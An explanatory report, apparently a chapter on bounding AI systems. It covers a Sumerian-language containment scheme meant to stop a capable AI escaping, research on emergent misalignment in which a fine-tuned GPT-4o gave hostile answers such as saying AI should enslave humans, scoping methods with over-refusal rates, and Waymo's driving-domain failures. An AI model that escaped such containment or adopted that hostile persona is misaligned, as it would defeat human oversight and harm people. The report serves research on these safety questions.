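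Sumerian died out about 4,000 years ago, probably fewer than 1,000 people can read it fluently, and it has no known relatives. The scientist would therefore find it hard to persuade anyone to help it escape. If it escaped anyway, Sumerian text on the internet would reveal it. Enough clay tablets survive that developers might be able to train a translation program on them, and if not, they could use Latin or invent a language. The post offers the scheme as one layer of protection among several, and does not claim that it would work as it stands.

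The language would limit whom the scientist could talk to, but not what it knew. It could learn psychology from a textbook in Sumerian, and formulas and computer code look much the same in any language. A commenter on the Sumerian post objected that a model with superhuman skill at physics and planning would be very dangerous even if it never learned a human language, since it could break into computers instead of persuading people. The reporter would also have to decide what counts as medical research. A paper on how a toxin paralyses the lungs probably does. Much of the safety would therefore depend on separating topics, which is harder than separating languages.

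### Where one language stops

Even the boundary between languages can be unclear. The sentence "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects 655 sentences that are valid in both of these languages and 1,143 that are valid in both Portuguese and Galician. To find them, Tichý and Libovický listed the words common to each pair of languages, searched news and encyclopedia text for sentences that used only those words, and asked native speakers and advanced students to check the most promising ones.

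They then ran the sentences through four widely used language identification programs, each of which has to choose a single language. OpenLID labelled 91% of the Czech-Slovak sentences as Czech, GlotLID 83%, and FastText only 38%. GlotLID labelled 97% of the Portuguese-Galician sentences as Portuguese. A Slovak service that used OpenLID to filter its input would reject about nine in ten of the Czech-Slovak sentences, although all of them are correct Slovak.

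More training data would not help here, because some text belongs to both the familiar language and the foreign one. If a sentence means the same in both, its language label hardly matters. The label does matter for *horká čokoláda*, which means different things in the two languages, so the system needs another fact, such as the customer's country.

Unusual spelling causes worse failures. When Tichý and Libovický rewrote Russian and four other languages in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, FastText, OpenLID and GlotLID did not recognise any of them. When they put spaces between the letters of English words, three of the four programs never recognised the text as English, and the fourth almost never did. A person who knew the language could read most of this text with a little effort.

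The programs also do worse on ordinary web pages than on the clean text that developers usually test them on. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label 373,230 lines of web text in languages they knew, covering 109 language varieties. The researchers scored eight programs by F1, which combines the share of a language's texts that a program finds with the share of its labels that are right, and has a maximum of 100. GlotLID averaged 96.5 on a standard collection of professional translations but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. The other seven averaged between 43.5 and 79.3 on the web text.

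Large language models can identify languages too. On a combined set of test data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 in 76 widely supported languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. On African languages it scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6, though newer models have probably narrowed this gap. An English-only or French-only rule is therefore fairly easy to enforce on ordinary text, but a rule for a language with few speakers online is not.

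People also sometimes disagree about the boundaries between languages. Volunteers disagreed on 3.2% of the 67,625 lines that more than one of them labelled, and over half of these disagreements were about which kind of Arabic a line was in. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues describe Arabic as a continuum, which makes any sharp boundary between its varieties somewhat arbitrary. Dialects cause similar problems in speech. In *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025), the most common errors on recordings of dialects included mistaking German for Luxembourgish or Dutch.

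Many people also mix languages in one conversation, so no single language label fits. A customer might ask in English about a letter from the bank and paste in two paragraphs of it in Spanish. Whoever writes the language restriction has to decide whether the chatbot may read the letter, and whether it may quote from it in the reply.

### Foreign text in English training data

Developers could instead try to confine a model during training by giving it text in only one language. For years, many researchers thought they had done this, and some were surprised when "English" models were good at other languages.

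In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022), Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute English models' ability to work in other languages partly to foreign text in their training data. They ran a language identification program on six supposedly English datasets used to train well-known models of the time. Each dataset contained between about 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages. Foreign text made up only 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa and 0.22% for T5, whose developers had used a classifier to filter it out.

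The identification program made mistakes too, so Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked 200 of the lines it had flagged in each collection. Most contained foreign text, but in a collection of stories, more than a quarter of the flagged lines were English, often scraps of dialogue. The wrongly flagged lines tended to be short and to contain non-standard English, so a stricter filter would remove more English dialect along with the foreign text.

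The small amount of foreign text had a large effect. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested the models in more than 50 languages, partly by having them label words by part of speech. T5 did better at this in German and Portuguese than a model deliberately trained on many languages. RoBERTa tended to do better in languages that had more text in its training data, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. A language's similarity to English predicted RoBERTa's performance less well. Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubted that anyone could train a truly monolingual model on a large scale.

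Training sets have since grown much larger. *ÜberWeb* (2026) describes a collection of 20 trillion tokens. If 0.1% of a collection that size were in the wrong language, that would be 20 billion tokens. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that many mainly English collections still contain a small share of other languages. Many developers now add other languages on purpose, which can improve a model's English. When the *ÜberWeb* team improved only the non-English half of the data for two-language models, scores on English tests rose for 12 of the 13 languages tested, with an average relative gain of 1.2%.

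The Sumerian scheme would face the same problem, because a program would have to translate millions of scientific papers and would probably leave some names, quotations and whole passages in English.

### What languages share inside a model

A model can also connect languages that were never paired in its training data. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained a single network to translate in several directions, using a marker at the start of each sentence to indicate the target language. They trained one version only on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish translation, yet it could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish.

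They measured quality by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a human translation:

| What the network learned from | BLEU, Portuguese to Spanish |
|---|---|
| Portuguese to English, and English to Spanish | 21.6 |
| Both of these pairs, in both directions | 24.8 |
| Portuguese to Spanish directly | 31.5 |

The network was clearly worse at translating between language pairs it had not been trained on, and worse still when the languages were unrelated. A larger network scored 9.1 when it translated directly from Spanish to Japanese, compared with 18.0 when it translated into English first. Still, the network could do more than the translation pairs in its training data would suggest. Researchers hoped to remove this kind of unplanned ability in a test of censoring a network's internal representations.

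One explanation is that the network represents a sentence's meaning in much the same way in every language. Johnson and colleagues studied a version that translated between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, and found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar activity inside the network, whichever language they were in.

Bilingual documents, such as a rental advert in French and English, might teach a model these connections. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by removing them. They trained small language models from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish. Some versions learned from ordinary web text, and others from the same text without the roughly 2% of documents that contained both languages. They also tried putting back only the documents with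 translations, or only those that mixed languages without translating:

| Training data | Translation (BLEU) | Answering questions across languages |
|---|---|---|
| All web text | 22.3 | 30.4% |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 | 27.5% |
| Only translations put back | 20.2 | 31.7% |
| Only mixed-language text put back | 12.4 | 29.5% |

In the question-answering test, which covered German and Spanish, the passage was in one language and the question and answer in the other. Removing the bilingual documents made translation much worse but had little effect on this test. The models had still learned which sentences correspond. In a middle layer, a sentence's closest match in the other language was its translation 92.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for models trained on everything. Accuracy at matching single words fell more, from 68.7% to 55.1%.

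Two languages may become linked in a model even if they never appear on the same page, perhaps because people use both to describe the same world. Models trained on data that kept languages apart still linked them, but these models were small and the languages all European, so the links might be weaker for pairs such as English and Thai.

Training a model in one language can also change its behaviour in others. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models on 24,576 pairs of English examples to prefer harmless continuations of a text to toxic ones. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model. It fell less for Llama 3, a larger model, from 64.2% to 20.1%,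 perhaps because they adjusted less than 2% of its parameters.

Li and colleagues traced this transfer between languages to units in the network that respond to toxic prompts in several languages. The English training made these units less active, which reduced toxicity in the other languages too. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which the model may connect less closely with English. Training models to refuse harmful requests has transferred less well between languages.

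This sharing helps a company that wants one safety measure to work everywhere, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to change a model in only one language, because they would have to retest all the others.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Topics are also hard to separate. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on examples of computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the original model rarely wrote such code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0%, with some recommending that AI enslave humanity.

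Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment*, the team's earlier conference paper, reports that the broad effect did not appear when the examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The first model seems to have learned how to write bad code and also something about what kind of assistant to be. Attempts to spread good behaviour through training rely on a similar effect, since training models on ethical advice also improved their behaviour elsewhere.

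The 20% figure depends a good deal on how researchers measure it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies use no more than about fifty questions, and that a different judge or cut-off can change the result. A model may also give bad answers because the fine-tuning has made it less competent.

Their own test, published in November 2026, is much stricter. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 narrow datasets, then used 3,202 test items to look for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, so a model trained to give bad medical advice could not count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour,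 so the bad answers caused the effect, not narrow fine-tuning by itself.

Domingues and colleagues also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. For example, one might become more deceptive and the other more abusive. The researchers trained each model only once on each collection, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

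*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation of how the effect spreads. Harmful training in four unrelated subjects relied on the same small part of the model's internal activity, which existed before the fine-tuning and which the paper links to a persona. Blocking this part during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding it to a model that hadn't received the harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Dividing a fixed amount of bad data among more subjects made broad misalignment worse.

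*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier research that found similar internal patterns in separately fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions such explanations because they depend on complicated and subjective manipulations of a model's internals. It compares internal representations to see whether the spread of misalignment is surprising, given what the model was like before fine-tuning. It also cites research that found broad misalignment easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. If so, developers who want to keep a change within one subject have to work against the model's natural tendency.

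Developers who fine-tune a model on a narrow topic may be able to predict where else its behaviour will change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the change affects answers to some questions much more than others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. A bank that fine-tuned a chatbot on its own customer records could use a method like this to choose which other subjects to retest.

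### Refusing everything off topic

If developers cannot limit a model's knowledge and habits to one subject, they can still try to block requests about other subjects. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) call this scoping in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. The range of questions a scoped model accepts is different from the range it can answer, because it may refuse questions it could answer well.

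The IBM-led team compared several ways to confine a language model to permitted subjects. The simplest is a system prompt, a standing instruction to answer only requests on those subjects and to say "I cannot answer that" to all others. They also tried fine-tuning on examples, usually 2,048 permitted requests with proper answers and 2,048 irrelevant ones with refusals. A third method leaves the model unchanged and adds a small classifier, which uses the average of the model's internal activity in each layer as it reads a request to determine whether it should answer. A fourth, called circuit breakers, trains the model so that irrelevant requests disrupt its internal representations, which prevents it from answering them properly.

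In one test, the team permitted only mathematics and programming. The model had to solve simple mathematical word problems and give the results of functions described in words. Training also included six kinds of irrelevant request, such as summarising articles and writing endings for stories. The team then tested the model on those six kinds and two new ones, question answering and general requests, such as for a recipe.

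| Method | Permitted requests wrongly refused | Irrelevant requests refused, trained kinds | Irrelevant requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Classifier on internal activity | 4% | 100% | 93% |

The fine-tuned model learned to refuse the six kinds of irrelevant request in its training data almost perfectly, but it still answered about half of the new ones. An image network with an "other" category failed similarly, recognising bottles as "other" but not hamsters. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data included more kinds of irrelevant request. The classifier handled new kinds much better, but it was tested on only two.

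These percentages understate the importance of wrongful refusals, because most of a company's customers probably ask about the right subject. Suppose a service gets 950 permitted requests and 50 that are irrelevant in some new way. The classifier would refuse about 46 of the irrelevant requests and 38 of the permitted ones, so nearly half of its refusals would be mistakes. The fine-tuned model would refuse only 26 of the irrelevant requests, but almost none of the permitted ones. It might well be the better choice for a homework helper.

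The results were worse when the team reversed the test, permitting the six language tasks and training the model to refuse mathematics and programming. The classifier still refused 91% of irrelevant requests of new kinds, but also 19% of permitted requests. With fine-tuning, the model refused only 1% of permitted requests, but only 28% of the irrelevant requests of new kinds. This may be because a broader permitted domain is harder to learn, or because the model saw only two kinds of irrelevant request in training instead of six. The test cannot separate these explanations.

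All these figures come from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. The other models in the study are also old and small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Within one family of models, the larger ones generally did better. Today's leading models follow instructions far more reliably, so a system prompt would probably work much better now than the 33% and 28% in the table.

Even with a better model, someone would have to decide where a topic ends. The study's categories came from separate collections of tasks, many with their own typical format, so a classifier might partly have learned to recognise the format instead of the subject. Yunis and colleagues also tried a finer boundary, permitting summaries of news but not other summaries, and found that several methods could enforce it. But a bank's customer may ask whether their pension is large enough to retire to Portugal, which involves tax,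 health care and immigration law as well as banking. Someone at the bank has to decide how much of that the chatbot should answer.

A scoping mistake does the bank little harm. The customer gets an unhelpful refusal, or advice on visas that the bank never meant to give. Scoping would be much less useful for Bounded AI, because a scoped model may still have the dangerous abilities that a bounded system is meant to lack, and only refuse requests to use them.

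## Can driving limits be specified and enforced on the road?

A car that drives outside its operational design domain (ODD) can kill someone, unlike a chatbot that goes off topic, and it may have only a few seconds to detect that it has left the domain. Robotaxis have now driven enough miles in American cities to show how well a written ODD works in practice.

### From a written limit to a stopped car

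To enforce a limit, the car has to sense a condition, compare it with the ODD, predict whether it is about to leave the ODD, and carry out its fallback in time. For example, if the town shuttle's sensor shows that rain is getting heavier, a computer estimates when the rain will pass the limit of 2.5 mm an hour, and the shuttle looks for a place to pull over. ISO's standard for describing ODDs doesn't cover this monitoring, so each company designs its own.

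Once the car has a reading, comparing it with the limit is easy. Getting the reading is also easy when a map or clock can check the limit, as with the shuttle's district and hours. California now relies on such checks in emergencies. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, officials can close an area to driverless cars during an incident, and any already inside must leave.

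As with the shuttle's roadworks, a car can detect new cones or standing water only through learned networks that interpret signals from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend guarding AI components with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered. They concede that this is difficult for cars, because a guard that checks for other vehicles usually needs machine learning to detect them. They suggest combining different kinds of perception, which are less likely to fail together. They also note that traditional safety engineering typically aims for less than one failure in a billion demands. By the 3/n rule, showing this through tests alone would take three billion trials without a failure.

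Prediction matters because a change in the weather can make a car's current position unsafe. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* gives the example of a car following another on a motorway. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. Suppose it starts to rain and the car needs 50% more distance. If it slows to 90 km/h, it needs 67.5 metres, and the gap to the car ahead grows by 2.8 metres a second, so the car is too close for about six seconds. The researchers check whether it could still brake hard enough during that time, and how long it would take to be safe again. If either result is unacceptable, the car should perform a fallback manoeuvre instead of driving on.

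A car also can't enforce a limit that nobody has set. *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) contains the ODD that Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, filed in California. It covers every type of road, all speed limits, all hours and "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The only weather it rules out is widespread snow or ice on the road. The ODD therefore allows a Waymo car to drive through a downpour that would keep the shuttle parked. Within this ODD, Waymo sets narrower limits of its own, which it can change for some or all of its cars at any time. The filing does not list these limits, although they probably restrict the cars more than the ODD does.

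### Why most alarms can be false

Cars rarely leave their domain, which makes even a good monitor hard to act on. Suppose one camera frame in 1,000 shows a situation outside the domain, and a monitor raises the alarm on 95% of these frames and on 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are outside the domain, and 95 of those set off the alarm. So do 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary frames. The share of alarms that are true is

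95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 2%.

At ten frames a second, the car would get a false alarm about every two seconds. If it stopped at every alarm, it would make 53 needless stops for every necessary one. Stopping at every alarm would be worthwhile only if continuing to drive outside the domain were more than 53 times as harmful as a needless stop.

Engineers can make the car wait for several alarms in a row, or give it other information:

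| Method | Outside scenes flagged | Ordinary scenes flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| Three frames in a row, independent errors | 86% | 0.01% | 87% |
| Three frames in a row, mostly persistent errors | 86% | 4% | 2% |
| One frame, during a flood warning | 95% | 5% | 68% |

Waiting for three alarms in a row works best when errors in different frames are independent. An ordinary scene then sets off all three with a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so waiting an extra fifth of a second removes nearly all the false alarms. But consecutive frames are almost identical, and a wet road that gleams like a pond in one will probably gleam in the next. The third row assumes that 4% of ordinary scenes fool the monitor in every frame, in which case waiting gains almost nothing. Misses can persist too. A network that mistakes a smooth sheet of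 water for asphalt may keep doing so until the car has driven into the water.

The last row shows the result if one frame in ten is outside the domain during a flood warning. The monitor is unchanged, but two thirds of its alarms are now correct. A forecast can therefore help more than extra frames, because it has different weaknesses from a camera.

### When the fallback is a person

Some companies have relied on a person to respond to hazards the car misses. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle hit a woman pushing a bicycle after its software kept reclassifying her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also turned off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the test driver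 to intervene, but the driver was looking at a phone.

People cross city streets away from crosswalks every day, so no realistic ODD for a city could have excluded them. Uber needed software that could handle these pedestrians and, until it had that, a driver who was paying attention.

The NTSB was already in a dispute with Tesla over how far a company may rely on drivers. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla had designed the system for roads without cross traffic but let drivers use it elsewhere. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where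 to use them. Another driver died in a very similar crash in Florida in 2019, and the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot as a contributing factor.

Tesla's position has some merit, because drivers can notice hazards that the car misses, and assistance might make an attentive driver safer on ordinary roads too. But a map can show which roads have cross traffic, so this limit was one of the easiest to enforce, and General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to mapped highways. Tesla's argument also depends on drivers staying attentive, and even a paid test driver in Tempe failed to do so. The NTSB can only make recommendations. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and checks on drivers' attention, but it still let drivers use automatic steering on roads with cross traffic.

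### Floods

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over. On April 20, 2026, an empty one in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the national road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The flood swept it into a creek. Another Waymo car had been in a flood-related incident in the same city about two weeks earlier, according to Electrek (2026).

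The car had detected the danger, but its software had a defect that let it slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. Better flood detection alone would not have prevented the incident. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

Waymo also narrowed its cars' domain on the day of the accident, before it had a permanent fix. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when the risk of flooding was high. These limits worked around the weakness, much like keeping a car parked when sunlight would dazzle its cameras, and they don't require a camera to recognise water.

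These measures did not keep Waymo's cars out of floods for long. A month later, cars drove into water in Atlanta, AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported. Water came nearly up to the headlights of one stalled car, and another took a journalist through several flooded roads before leaving her stranded. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. By October it said it had fixed the problem, and it opened its San Antonio service to everyone with the app, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

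On November 18 a storm dropped 58.7 mm of rain on central San Francisco, nearly as much as the city usually gets in the whole month. Waymo told reporters that it had watched the storm for hours beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported that Waymo still did not suspend service until after 11 a.m. and that, according to the mayor, at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets. The spring recall had concerned faster roads, but some of these cars were at ordinary city intersections.

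Waymo responded to the forecast of the next storm by stopping its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This kind of limit is easy to enforce because it takes all the cars off the road. It is also crude, because it removes cars from hills where water never collects, and passengers lose the service even if the storm turns out to be mild.

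The flooded streets in San Francisco were apparently inside Waymo's written ODD, which includes all rain and excludes only snow and ice. Even a monitor that enforced the filed limits perfectly would therefore have let the cars keep driving.

### Construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, CBS News reported in *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles*. Freeways have no crosswalks or traffic lights, but road crews often close lanes and ramps.

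NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another notice from Waymo, describes six incidents in Phoenix the following April in which cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

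The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could have put them on a map, and part of the remedy was to identify such closures better in advance. The cars had to rely on perception to detect any that were not identified. The new software improved their recognition of construction zones and gave those zones higher priority. It also made a car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a sensible response to an alarm that is often false, because an unnecessary slowdown usually does much less harm than an unnecessary stop.

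Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25, but the problem returned in November, when three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV noted that the incidents happened despite the corrections made after May. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states too.

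A car can use its map to stay off freeways, but avoiding construction zones would have required the perception that had just failed. The DMV therefore had to ban the cars from all freeways to keep them out of the small part under construction. Waymo can regain access by showing that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### Crash rates inside the service areas

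These incidents make up a very small part of Waymo's driving. The company reported that nobody was hurt in the San Antonio flood or in the November construction-zone incidents on Route 101, and its overall crash record is very good.

Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers across 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. Counting crashes regardless of fault, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury. Waymo puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 and that human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance.

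Waymo produced these figures itself, and its employees also wrote many of the earlier comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes one of these, covering 56.7 million miles, in which collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Insurance claims provide a partial check, since other people file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles that the reinsurance company Swiss Re worked on with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers, and property damage claims were 88% lower. Compared only with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 90% and 86%. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling.

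Differences this large are unlikely to come from Waymo's choice of method alone. But they are averages over the conditions the cars usually meet. About 90% of the miles in the comparison came from Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles, according to Waymo's mileage figures up to March 2026. San Antonio was not among the five areas compared. Floods are rare in these miles, so the cars could handle them badly with almost no effect on the average, as with the sign detector's errors on rare signs. Waymo also says the comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets, so it is not evidence about freeways.

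Waymo's cars also stay off the road in some storms, while many people keep driving. This probably makes Waymo look slightly safer in comparisons with people who drive in all weather. Avoiding storms is also one way domain restriction is supposed to prevent crashes.

Waymo's service has grown despite the restrictions. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a decision by the state commission that licenses paid rides, describes how the service's domain grew in California. In 2022 it covered San Francisco and part of the county to the south. Regulators added parts of Los Angeles in 2024 and San José in 2025. In August 2026 the commission approved paid driverless rides in a further expansion that includes San Diego and Sacramento. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles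 of new territory in five cities within a single week in October. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

In the latest California expansion, the permitted area grew but the written limits on weather, speed and road type stayed the same. Geographical limits are the easiest to enforce, and Waymo checks how its system performs in each new area before it removes the drivers. Other limits may be harder to extend. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in snow two months later.

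### Whether stopping is safe

When a car leaves its domain, it usually falls back to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the side of the road. Stopping can create new dangers, especially when many cars do it at once.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

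Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times during the power cut, according to company data reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Some cars must have stopped more than once, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the company's fleet in the city at about 1,000. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that people had to retrieve vehicles in person in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

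Plaut argued for systems that ask for help on the grounds that one person can oversee many of them. This works when requests are spread out, but a power cut makes many cars ask for help at once. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars each ask once every 100 minutes, and the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. The staff receive only 10 requests a minute, so few cars wait long. If a power cut makes each moving car ask every 20 minutes, requests start at 50 a minute, and the queue grows until 600 cars are waiting and the 400 still moving send only 20 requests a minute. Staff with twice the capacity they normally need can therefore leave most of a fleet standing in the road.

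In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. A Level 4 car is supposed to reach a safe state without help, so he thinks a car that waits for remote help by pausing in a lane of traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. If the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, remote staff could not have helped.

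A flood can make stopping dangerous too. During the November storm, one passenger sat for half an hour in a Waymo car that had stopped at a flooded San Francisco intersection, until remote operators moved it to the right-hand lane. California's new emergency zones don't fully solve this problem, because a car stalled inside one can't obey an order to leave.

Making the cars generally more cautious would have helped in San Antonio, where a car drove on when it should have stopped, but it would have worsened the problem during the power cut, when many cars stopped unnecessarily. Waymo responded to the power cut by sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. Like flood warnings, this information from outside the car can make the right action clearer without better cameras.

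Waymo also apologised for the disruption and told the city that it was training more of its hotline staff and prioritising requests. But at a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. Without that number, the city cannot estimate how many cars would be left waiting in the next power cut.
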